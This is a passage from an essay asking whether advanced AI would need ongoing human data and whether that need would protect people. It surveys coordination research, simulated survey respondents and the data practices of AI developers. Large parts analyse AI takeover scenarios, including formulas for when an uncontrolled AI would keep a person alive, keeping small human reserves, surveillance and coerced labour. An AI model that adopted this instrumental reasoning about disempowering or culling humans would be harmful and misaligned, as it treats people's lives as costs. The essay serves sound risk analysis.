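The third and fourth rows show that two versions of DORA, produced by the same method from different random starting points, each did badly among copies of the other. DORA's trouble with SearchBot therefore shows only that its conventions are incompatible with human ones, not that either set is better.

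All the opponents in the full game were programs. A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested DORA and some newer agents with 62 people in 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The new agents, called Diplodocus, maximised

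expected score − λ·KL(agent's policy‖human policy),

where a policy is the list of probabilities for each possible move, and the human policy came from a model that imitates recorded games. This is the same kind of penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting policy, with λ in place of β. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B would raise the expected score by two percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it plays B 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001, almost always.

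The better-placed Diplodocus agent averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. That is close to an equal share, so DORA was roughly an average player and failed much less badly than its reputation suggests. The error margins were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

Human data improved play with people, but starting from it wasn't enough. In a separate test against a mix of programs, an agent that started from human games and then trained freely scored 15%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. Free training had let the first agent drift from human conventions. Diplodocus stayed close to them because it was penalized throughout training for departing from a fixed human policy. Recorded games were enough for this, so the result supports a need for human data but not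 for a continuing supply of it, at least while Diplomacy players keep the same habits.

### Cooperation without human data

Other researchers soon trained good partners without any human games. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues first trained 32 *Overcooked* agents by self-play from different random starting points. They kept three versions of each agent, from a complete beginner to an expert, and trained a new agent to work with all 96. The new agent had to adapt because its partners differed in habits and skill.

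In a study with 114 people, this agent and its human partners delivered more dishes than any other pairing, and people preferred it even to an agent trained with a model of human players. But that model learned from very little data, because the researchers had collected only five human games per kitchen and set half of the data aside for testing. Varied artificial partners can therefore replace a small amount of human data, though a larger amount might still have been useful. The agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) even scored higher in *Overcooked* than the average for people paired with an expert human partner, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

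*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tried essentially the experiment Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Its agents trained by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, and this alone made them better partners for people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. In games with 73 people, it scored highest of the six agents tested, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the kitchens used for the test, though most of the others had. None of the six had trained on human games, so the study can't show how much such data would have added.

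The 2019 result therefore no longer shows that an *Overcooked* agent needs human data to be a good partner. But the scoring rule in *Overcooked* already defines what both players are supposed to want, so the agent doesn't have to learn this from people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though making it takes many more moves. An agent trained on the score alone disrupts this plan, because the score doesn't account for a preference for tomatoes.

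The remedy in that paper is to train the agent with artificial partners who have many different preferences, so that it can recognise a tomato lover and help. This works without human training data, but the agent still has to learn a person's preference from that person. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If a task's reward fits poorly with how people approach the task, their method, like any other without human data, may produce poor partners.

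Some human conventions are easier to guess than others. People without a common language can hold up fingers to show how many of something they want, because the signal resembles its meaning. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that a network that compares the features of signals and objects can learn such conventions without human data, well enough to coordinate with people. Comparing features wouldn't help with an arbitrary convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) reported that coordination with people in the card game Hanabi was still an open problem. They released only 3,079 human games for other researchers to train on, to encourage methods that need little data.

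Training on an enormous amount of text about how people behave doesn't make today's language models good at coordinating in real time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a car and another a pedestrian at a crossing. Players earned 50 points for passing first, lost points for changing speed, and received a large penalty for a collision. The researchers then had five language models, mostly lighter versions, choose what to do at moments from these recordings. Three raised the estimated risk of collision without getting through first more often. GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk but was too cautious.

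Yang and colleagues compared good encounters with bad ones and identified three principles. The players should make clear early who will go first, one should yield when the other claims priority, and both should respect whoever has the advantage in speed and position. Adding these principles to the prompt improved all five models. A small model trained to follow them then played live with people and scored nearly four times as high as the baseline and 43% higher than pairs of people did. So 96 participants supplied all the new human data, and a short set of instructions captured most of its value. Those instructions might fail in a city with different habits, and someone would have to record encounters there to find out.

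### Can a model answer for people?

If models have enough information about people, a developer could ask a simulated person instead of a real one. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours, and a language model given the transcript then answered survey questions as that person.

Reports often describe the simulations as 85% accurate, but this isn't the share of answers they got right. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey about 69% of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, and

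69% / 81% ≈ 0.85.

Simulations based only on a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 0.71 on the same measure. The interview raised the score considerably, but the model could achieve most of that score with a rough description and what it had already learned about Americans.

A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between twin and person was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers or the average answer.

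The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because agreement and correlation measure different things. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a simulation that predicts yes for everyone will be right 80% of the time but provide no information about who answers no. A simulated population can therefore look realistic in a survey report but be of little use for finding the minority who disagree. That minority is part of the tail that model collapse also threatens.

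Simulations do better at predicting averages in experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. It did at least as well on studies that hadn't been published when its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered the results. A developer who wants to know which of two messages will persuade more people may not need to ask anyone, at least if the topic is familiar and the public still resembles the one in the training data.

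Park and colleagues' simulations also needed a two-hour interview with each person. A simulation can then answer questions indefinitely, but it doesn't include anything that happens to the person after the interview. If a woman interviewed in January loses her job in March, her simulation will still give her January opinions about unemployment benefits unless someone updates it. A simulation can reduce how often a developer has to ask people, but only new data from people can show whether it is still accurate.

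### Watching instead of asking

Developers can also collect records of behaviour without asking anyone to answer questions. Supermarket tills record what people buy, phones record where they go, and a chatbot's logs show which answers made users give up. These records are current and cost little to collect, and people can't carelessly have a chatbot fill them in.

People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Someone who eats biscuits every night may wish the shop would stop offering them. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied a similar problem on Twitter, where an algorithm chose posts that users were likely to click on, share or answer. Users did not say they preferred the political posts it selected to those in a chronological feed. Developers could reduce this problem by combining clicks with occasional questions to users, but the answers would also come from people.

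Sensors can replace people more completely as sources on physical events. With nobody there, a gauge can detect that a river has flooded a road, and a satellite can show that a bridge has collapsed. Sensors can't determine who won a local election or whether a village has renamed its high street, because these facts exist only through people's decisions. A machine can read the election result from an official website, which reduces the need for a journalist to report it, but the result still depends on people voting.

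Passive records therefore reduce much of the human effort in data collection, but the data still comes from people. This supports the argument that AI needs living people. It also means that people may supply the data without agreeing to it, being paid for it or even knowing about it.

### How fast does an archive of people go out of date?

In 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much worse language models are at predicting text written after their training data ends. They trained models on text from before 2018 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity was about 6% to 16% higher, depending on the type of text, than for similar models whose training data also covered the later years. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, but updating them with newer text reduced it.

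An average of a few per cent hides large differences between words. Most of the grammar and vocabulary of 2017 still worked in 2019, but the names in the news had changed. Facts also go out of date at very different rates. The boiling point of water will be the same in a century, but if a tenth of a town's shops close or change hands every year, a directory of them will be only about 35% correct (0.9¹⁰) after ten years.

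Chatbots can look up recent facts with a search engine, so developers don't have to retrain a model every time a shop closes. In 2023, Tu Vu and colleagues found that adding search results to the prompt greatly improved models' answers to questions about current facts. But search still depends on fresh data, so somebody or something has to report online that the shop has closed.

Opinions are harder to keep current because nobody knows in advance which ones will change. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2023. Opinion on abortion moved much less, even over a longer period. The share who wanted it to be legal only under certain circumstances was 54% in 1975 and 51% in 2023. Someone with every poll taken up to 1996 couldn't have known that support for same-sex marriage would rise by 44 points.

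A simple model shows how much a recent answer is worth. Suppose about half the public holds an opinion, and the share drifts up or down at random by about two percentage points a year. If n people answered a poll t years ago, the expected squared error today is about

0.25/n + t·0.02².

With unlimited answers from 25 years ago, the first term disappears and the typical error is √(25 × 0.0004), or 10 percentage points. Asking 25 randomly chosen people today gives the same typical error, since √(0.25/25) is also 0.1. Asking 1,000 reduces it to 1.6 points.

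This calculation supports premise 3, because no amount of old data can make up for the missing years. But it also shows that following an average takes little fresh data. A system could get separate figures for 5,000 groups by asking 1,000 people in each, or five million people in total, which is less than a tenth of a per cent of humanity. It would need to hear from everyone only if it had to know what each person wanted, for example because it worked for them.

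### What chip workers know

AI may also need people to learn know-how that nobody has written down. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None of those he studied succeeded using written sources alone, and the ones that did succeed had personal contact with people who had already built one. An AI that had read every textbook might face the same difficulty in a chip factory.

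In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular problem, and similar knowledge exists throughout the economy.

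Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, replies that companies would already have trained AI on this know-how, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out for itself by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee isn't sure how much profit there would be. Factories would save on salaries, but he expects that they have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for when something goes wrong. Cotra answers that the main gain would be more factories, since demand for AI chips is growing faster than production. If a lack of expertise is holding back new factories, as Lee suspects, her case seems stronger, because a machine with that expertise could be copied to every site.

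Her second reply has some historical support. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme had to resume making a material code-named Fogbank, years after it had stopped. Few records had survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the old process, but the new batches had problems. After years of work, their experiments revealed that the original material had depended on an impurity that the cleaner modern process removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of their knowledge would have left it out.

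Fogbank also shows that Lee is right about the delay. Trial and error took years for a single material, and a chip factory has far more steps. But the engineers lacked a fact about chemistry, and people aren't the only source of such facts, however long they take to recover. Undocumented know-how therefore doesn't satisfy premise 3 the way a person's wishes do. This know-how is data for skill that nobody has collected yet. New machines will create more of it, but their operators, who could be robots, will acquire it.

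### Which goals require data about people?

Better computers won't remove the need for current data about people, but not every AI would have that need. A system that serves people has to know what they want, one that trades with them has to know what they will pay for, and one that tries to persuade them has to know what they believe. Systems with harmful aims can need this data too, just as a fraudster has to understand his victims.

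An AI with other goals would need this data only if the data could change its decisions. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is

average result when choosing after learning the fact − best average result when choosing without it.

Suppose an AI has to build a power station and can choose between two sites. The first costs nothing extra unless the residents object, but there is a 30% chance that they will, causing delays that cost $40 million. The second costs an extra $10 million, and nobody would object. Without asking the residents, the AI should expect to lose $12 million at the first site and $10 million at the second, so it picks the second. If it asks first, it can use the second site only if the residents object to the first. This lowers the expected extra cost to $3 million, so knowing what the residents think is worth $7 million.

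Now suppose the residents can no longer delay the work. An AI that cares only about costs will build on the first site whatever they think, so it has no reason to ask them. An AI that counts their objections as harms in themselves would still have one.

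## Would an AI that needed human data protect the people who supply it?

Suppose the first three premises are true, so that capable AI needs fresh human data, will go on needing it, and can get it only from living people. Premise 4 must then link this need to the welfare of the people who supply the data. It covers several outcomes, because the AI might keep some or most people alive and might or might not treat them well. A zoo, for example, may treat its tigers well but keep only a few.

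### Whose need is it?

A trained model keeps working without new data, so the party that needs the data is whoever wants an updated or better model. At present that is the developer, who might lose customers to a rival if the supply of ratings stopped.

An AI could itself need human data if it wanted to learn more or to train a successor. But a capable AI might not want a successor. Suppose an AI's only goal is to increase the output of one steelworks. A successor trained on new data might run the steelworks better, or it might develop a different goal during training and close the steelworks. The current AI could reasonably decide to keep its existing parameters, and it would then have no use for human training data.

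Competition, however, increases the need for human data, because an AI that never learns anything new will fall behind one that does. The need is therefore greatest while several developers or AI systems compete, and it would shrink if one of them won. This is a problem for premise 4, because the AI that had won would have the power to decide whether people live.

### The parable of the bees

The case for protection is easiest to see with bees. People today could probably exterminate honeybees, which sting them, but instead they build hives and study bee diseases. They would do so even if nobody liked bees, because farmers need their crops pollinated. A few thoughtful bees in 10,000 BC, noticing how clever people were becoming, might have feared that people would soon remake the countryside and wipe out bees on purpose or by accident. They might have concluded that bees should devote themselves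 to preventing this. Their fear wouldn't have been silly, but it would have overlooked people's need for pollination.

According to this argument, if people have something that AI can't easily replace, AI will look after them for the same selfish reason that people look after bees. It might do so even before it knows what that something is. The parable is also a counterexample to the common assumption that a vastly stronger party will destroy a weaker one, since people are far stronger than bees.

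However, farmers need only some bees. David Kleijn and colleagues found in 2015 that 2% of wild bee species made almost 80% of wild bees' visits to crops, and that threatened species rarely visited crops. They concluded that crop pollination isn't a sufficient argument for conserving wild pollinators. A farmer who cared only about crop pollination would protect a few common species and could let most of the roughly 20,000 others die out.

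### How many people would be enough?

The same problem arises with people. Suppose an AI wants data from every kind of person and keeps a random sample of humanity. If a share p of people has some trait, the chance that nobody in a sample of n people has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% certain of including at least one person with the trait, the AI needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

| How common the trait is | People needed | Share of humanity |
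| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 | 0.00006% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 4.6 million | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3.6 billion | 44% |

The figure in the last row is lower than the formula would give because the AI is drawing from a finite population, in which only about eight living people have such a trait. The AI may need more than one person with a trait, but finding 100 people with a 1-in-1,000 trait would take a sample of only about 125,000.

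Some human variety exists only in groups. Nobody can hold a conversation in a language with one speaker left, and keeping a random sample of people would break up most small communities. An AI that needed this variety could keep whole villages instead. Keeping 1,000 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would take at most seven million people, less than 0.1% of humanity.

An AI's need for data would protect nearly everyone only if the AI had to know what each person wanted. A system that serves people or sells them things does need to know this, but that doesn't explain why an AI with other plans would keep them as customers.

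In the exchange that Kaj Sotala started in 2012, one participant argued that many superintelligent AIs would study humanity for billions of years, including an AI that only wanted as many gold atoms as possible. He reasoned that such an AI might one day meet hostile aliens, and the history of the species that built it would be one of its few clues about what aliens could be like.

The replies were mostly about diminishing returns. An AI would get fewer useful insights from each additional unit of resources it put into studying people, so it would stop while the study was still using a tiny part of its resources. One person thought a single generation of people would provide more than enough data. Another pointed out that even if humanity were an inexhaustible subject, studying people would also have to be a better use of the AI's resources than anything else. The AI could study other AIs,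 or create new forms of life and experiment on them, whereas nobody can rerun human history with changes.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves imply extinction, though. A tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's budget could support everyone now alive many times over. But a fixed budget for studying intelligent life doesn't have to be spent on the people who exist when the study starts.

### When is a person worth keeping?

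For an AI that cares about people only as sources of data, keeping one more person makes sense if

v > c + r and c + r < s.

Here v is what that person's data is worth to the AI, and c is what the AI gives up to support the person, including other uses of the land and energy. The expected loss from the risk the person poses is r, and s is the least the AI would have to give up to get the same data another way.

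Suppose a doctor's judgments are worth $50,000 a year to the AI, her upkeep costs $10,000 and the risk costs $1,000. If the best substitute costs $20,000, the AI keeps her. If the substitute's price falls to $5,000, it doesn't, even though her judgments are still worth $50,000. Sotala's condition that people must supply something irreplaceable effectively makes s infinite, which satisfies the second inequality but doesn't affect the first.

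The first gets harder to satisfy as the number of people grows. When an AI estimates an average from n people, its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the error costs it K/n, one more person saves it about K/n², and it should stop adding people when this saving equals c + r:

n = √(K / (c + r)).

If an AI's need for data justified keeping one million people, the data would have to become 100 times as valuable to justify keeping ten million, and 64 million times as valuable to justify keeping eight billion. Other kinds of data lose value at different rates as the sample grows, and data on rare cases stay valuable for longer than data on averages, but the sampling table gives no reason to think these differences would be large enough to justify keeping everyone.

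Defenders of the argument can reply that c is very small. People grow their own food and build their own houses, so an AI wouldn't have to feed or house them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could use all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people where they are, so even slightly useful data might be reason enough to do so.

This is a decent reply for an AI that can already use resources throughout the solar system. An AI confined to Earth would compete with people for power stations and land, which makes c much larger. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post about a future in which people survive without control, places the remaining risk of extinction in this transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. It also notes that where people care about preserving species, the species still under pressure tend to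 be those that take a lot of resources to preserve.

Using fewer resources to support people doesn't reduce r either. People who have built one powerful AI could build another with different goals, and the second might be a serious rival even if its makers weren't. An AI could lower this risk by watching people closely or taking away their computers. These restrictions might save people's lives by making them safer to keep, but they wouldn't be good treatment.

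### Keeping options open

An AI might also keep people alive because it isn't sure that it can do without them. It could leave them alone this year and change its mind next year, but if it killed them all, it couldn't recover data it later turned out to need.

Suppose the AI estimates a 1% chance that living people will have data worth 1,000 units to it, and that leaving everyone alive means giving up 5 units. The chance of getting that data is worth 1% of 1,000, or 10 units, which is more than the 5 it gives up, so the AI should leave people alive even if it is 99% sure it has no use for them. This version of the argument therefore works even if premise 2 is uncertain.

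But suppose that a reserve of a few million people would preserve 95% of the option's value and require giving up 0.01 units. Keeping everyone else would add only 0.5 units and require giving up almost 5. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to keep a reserve, but it is a reason to keep most people only if the AI can't tell in advance what sort of people to include. Even then, the sample of 4.6 million would include many of the kinds of people it might turn out to need.

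Stored minds might one day make the reserve unnecessary. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which analyses how advanced AI could lock in a society's values for a very long time, suggests that a later civilisation could use whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, to ask people what they thought about new choices. Without emulation, it could preserve specially designed AI minds and ask those. If so, killing people would destroy less information than it seems to, and the argument from irreversibility would be much weaker.

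Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. In 2024, scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram isn't a working mind. An emulation would also go out of date, like the simulated people built from interviews. The AI could give it new experiences in a simulated world, but would then depend on something very like a living person, whose welfare would raise the same questions.

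Irreversibility can also count against protecting people. If people build a rival AI that defeats the first one, the first AI can't undo that either. A cautious AI would have to compare two irreversible losses, and it might well consider losing a data source the smaller one.

### Hens, cats and people

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the inference that an AI that needed people would treat them well. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The supplement discusses hopes that AI will keep people around because it values truth, art or simplicity, and replaces these appealing words with a neutral one, "symmetry".

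People are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical, or into better wheel factories. Even if it specifically valued symmetrical humans, it would have no special reason to keep the existing ones, because it would do best by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, or engineering a better one, and storing the copies using as few resources as possible.

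Chickens are evidence that needing what animals supply isn't enough to make people treat them well. People still have no better way to get eggs than from hens, so hens are irreplaceable for now. Yet factory farms put them in dreadful conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also bred hens that lay faster, and meat chickens whose breasts can grow so large that the birds can't walk. When conditions improve, it is largely because some people care about chickens and pressure the farms. The farms themselves may not last, since companies are trying to make meat without animals. If they succeeded, far fewer cows would exist.

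Pet cats no longer have to hunt for food, and it would be odd to call domestication a catastrophe for them. An AI might likewise domesticate people and give them better lives than they manage on their own. But most owners feed their cats because they are fond of them, not because they need mice caught, so the example doesn't show that selfish need alone would lead an AI to treat people well.

A more serious objection is that mistreating people would change the data they supply, whereas a miserable hen still lays ordinary eggs. Someone locked in a cell wouldn't ask a forum how to fix a dripping tap, so an AI that wanted to know how people ordinarily live would have to let them live that way. Selective breeding, which makes hens lay more eggs, would also distort human data, because a population bred to answer questions patiently would no longer be representative of humanity.

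This objection rules out the crudest kind of farm for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the AI would treat people well, because ordinary lives include poverty, illness and war. An AI that studied grief would need some of its subjects to lose people they loved. One critic made a similar point in the 2012 exchange. He thought that people kept for the study of history would probably have the poor living standards and short lives of the past, perhaps as simulations or in a staged world they believed was real.

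Needing data from living people can give researchers a reason to keep track of them but not to cure them, as it did in the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe how the disease progressed without treatment. The researchers offered the men free meals and burial insurance but didn't tell them what they had. When penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it because curing the men would have ended the data collection. They continued until a newspaper story exposed the study in 1972.

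Need sometimes leads to better treatment, usually when the weaker party can refuse. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and rarely touch their young, though the young would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents much more often when hunting among the monkeys than elsewhere. Venkataraman once saw a wolf seize a young gelada. The adults made it drop the infant, drove it off and kept it from returning, so it lost a good hunting ground.

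The Black Death of the 14th century is a similar case on a much larger scale. It killed so many people that landowners across Europe were short of workers. In England, wages rose over the following century despite laws to hold them down, partly because workers could leave for a better master. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually responded to the shortage by tying peasants to the land. Historians still dispute why the outcomes differed, but the landowners' need for workers didn't determine how they treated them.

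People who supply data to an AI would be in the English position only if they could withhold it. They could if the AI needed willing answers and couldn't force people to give them. But passive records of behaviour can be collected whether or not people are willing, and an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would presumably also be good at getting answers out of people.

### How developers treat their sources

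AI developers need human data today, so their conduct is limited evidence of whether that need leads to protecting the people who supply it. They pay for some of the data. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth over $250 million across five years, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The money goes to whoever controls access to the data. News Corp employs its journalists, but Reddit's users wrote their posts unpaid and receive no share.

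Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, made a similar agreement with OpenAI in 2024. Some users objected and tried to delete or deface their old answers. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Users could stop contributing new answers, but they could not withdraw those they had already supplied.

By then people were posting less anyway. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was weaker. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. The site lost posts from experienced users as well as beginners. AI developers had unintentionally damaged one of their best public sources of data about programming. They may not have minded much, since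 many of the missing questions were now in their own chat logs.

Book authors did better through the courts. In 2024 a group of them sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and in July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each eligible work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that this was too little.

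The settlement is weaker evidence of a need for authors than its size suggests. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that obtaining the pirated copies was unlawful. According to the Los Angeles Times, the payment was for acquiring and storing those copies. Anthropic's need for the text had led it to take the books, and copyright law then made it pay. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which the court allowed. An author receives one royalty when a copy is sold new and nothing when it is resold.

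Disputes over scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, follow the same pattern. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site over 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputed the claims. Google had agreed to pay for Reddit's data, but Reddit was relying on a court to get payment from Anthropic.

Wikipedia is the clearest test, because nearly every AI developer uses it and volunteers maintain it. Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors kept falling, with particularly steep drops in new registrations and in editors of Wikipedias in emerging languages. These are among the languages for which developers have the least text. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, links the decline to AI tools that answer people's questions without sending them to the site,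 where some would have started editing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) reports that human readership is declining, but that changes in how the foundation identifies automated traffic make the precise extent hard to determine. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* describes an attempt to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began showing above its American search results by default in May 2024. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan at the University of Washington compared visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, since Google hadn't yet made the summaries a default in Germany or France.

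They estimate that the summaries reduced these visits by about 5%, or roughly 100 million a month. In an earlier version of their paper, they used page views instead and estimated a decline of about 15%. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and Google objects that the data combines all search engines. A 5% loss wouldn't ruin Wikipedia, but it was caused by a company that depends on Wikipedia's articles.

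Some suppliers of data have fared better. The Wikimedia Foundation has won new paying clients for Wikimedia Enterprise, its service for companies that use its content in bulk. Developers also pay some lawyers and doctors well for grading answers, because those experts can easily find other work.

A single AI might also behave better than several companies. Suppose supporting Wikipedia costs 5 units and brings ten developers 2 units each. Together they would gain 20, but none of them will pay 5 to get 2, and each hopes another will pay. A single AI that received all 20 would pay the 5. Competition may therefore cause some of the neglect, and a lone AI with a lasting need for human data would have more reason to maintain its sources.

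On the other hand, companies answer to courts, customers and employees, many of whom care about writers. Most of the protection in these cases came from that outside pressure. An AI that had escaped human control would face much less of it, so its need for data would be the main reason left to protect writers.

### Data and electricians

AI also depends on people physically. People mine the quartz for silicon wafers, repair the machines that make the chips, and fix cables when they fail. Samuel Butler based his version of the argument on this kind of need in 1863, and at present it protects people much more than the need for data does. Existing models could keep running if people stopped writing, but if everyone died, the data centres would probably lose power within days.

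In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when this dependence might end. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every person suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or they would destroy themselves too.

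She forecasts that such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with her, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which both spread much more slowly than he once expected. He thinks today's humanoid robots are far less skilled than human hands and far less durable than human bodies. Cotra suspects that the robots' main weakness is their control software, which is improving fast. She also won't rule out that very capable AI could design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and need few humanoid robots.

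The number of people an AI needs could fall a long way before the AI became fully self-sufficient, and that decline also matters for premise 4. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI. That is at most about 1% of humanity, so even today's dependence protects most people only indirectly, through the economy that feeds and trains those workers.

Cotra and Lee also discuss a world in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doubts a few thousand people would be enough, because the last 1% of each job is spread all over the world. For example, if the AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

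Workers with earpieces, like hens and conscripted peasants, would be needed but not treated well. Cotra adds that once an AI needs only thousands of people, or hundreds, it could rely on those it had coerced and those who had willingly joined its side. Everyone else would then lose the protection of being needed, years before the AI could do without people entirely.

Her other forecasts suggest that the need for data might fade first. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she calls AI "adequate" in a field when it can make any progress without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up. At supremacy, people's work is no longer worth the food they eat or the trouble of dealing with them. She expects AI to reach all three stages in AI research before it does so in the industries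 that produce chips and power.

She predicts that the AIs that came out of that research could learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than developers have to provide now, and would use this ability to learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making. In that sequence, the AIs largely stop needing human data to learn skills while they still need people to keep the power on. Data about people is a partial exception, because the supremacy she describes in the physical world covers only goals whose success an alien could judge. An alien could judge whether a rocket launched or a plant generated energy, but not whether someone likes their kitchen.
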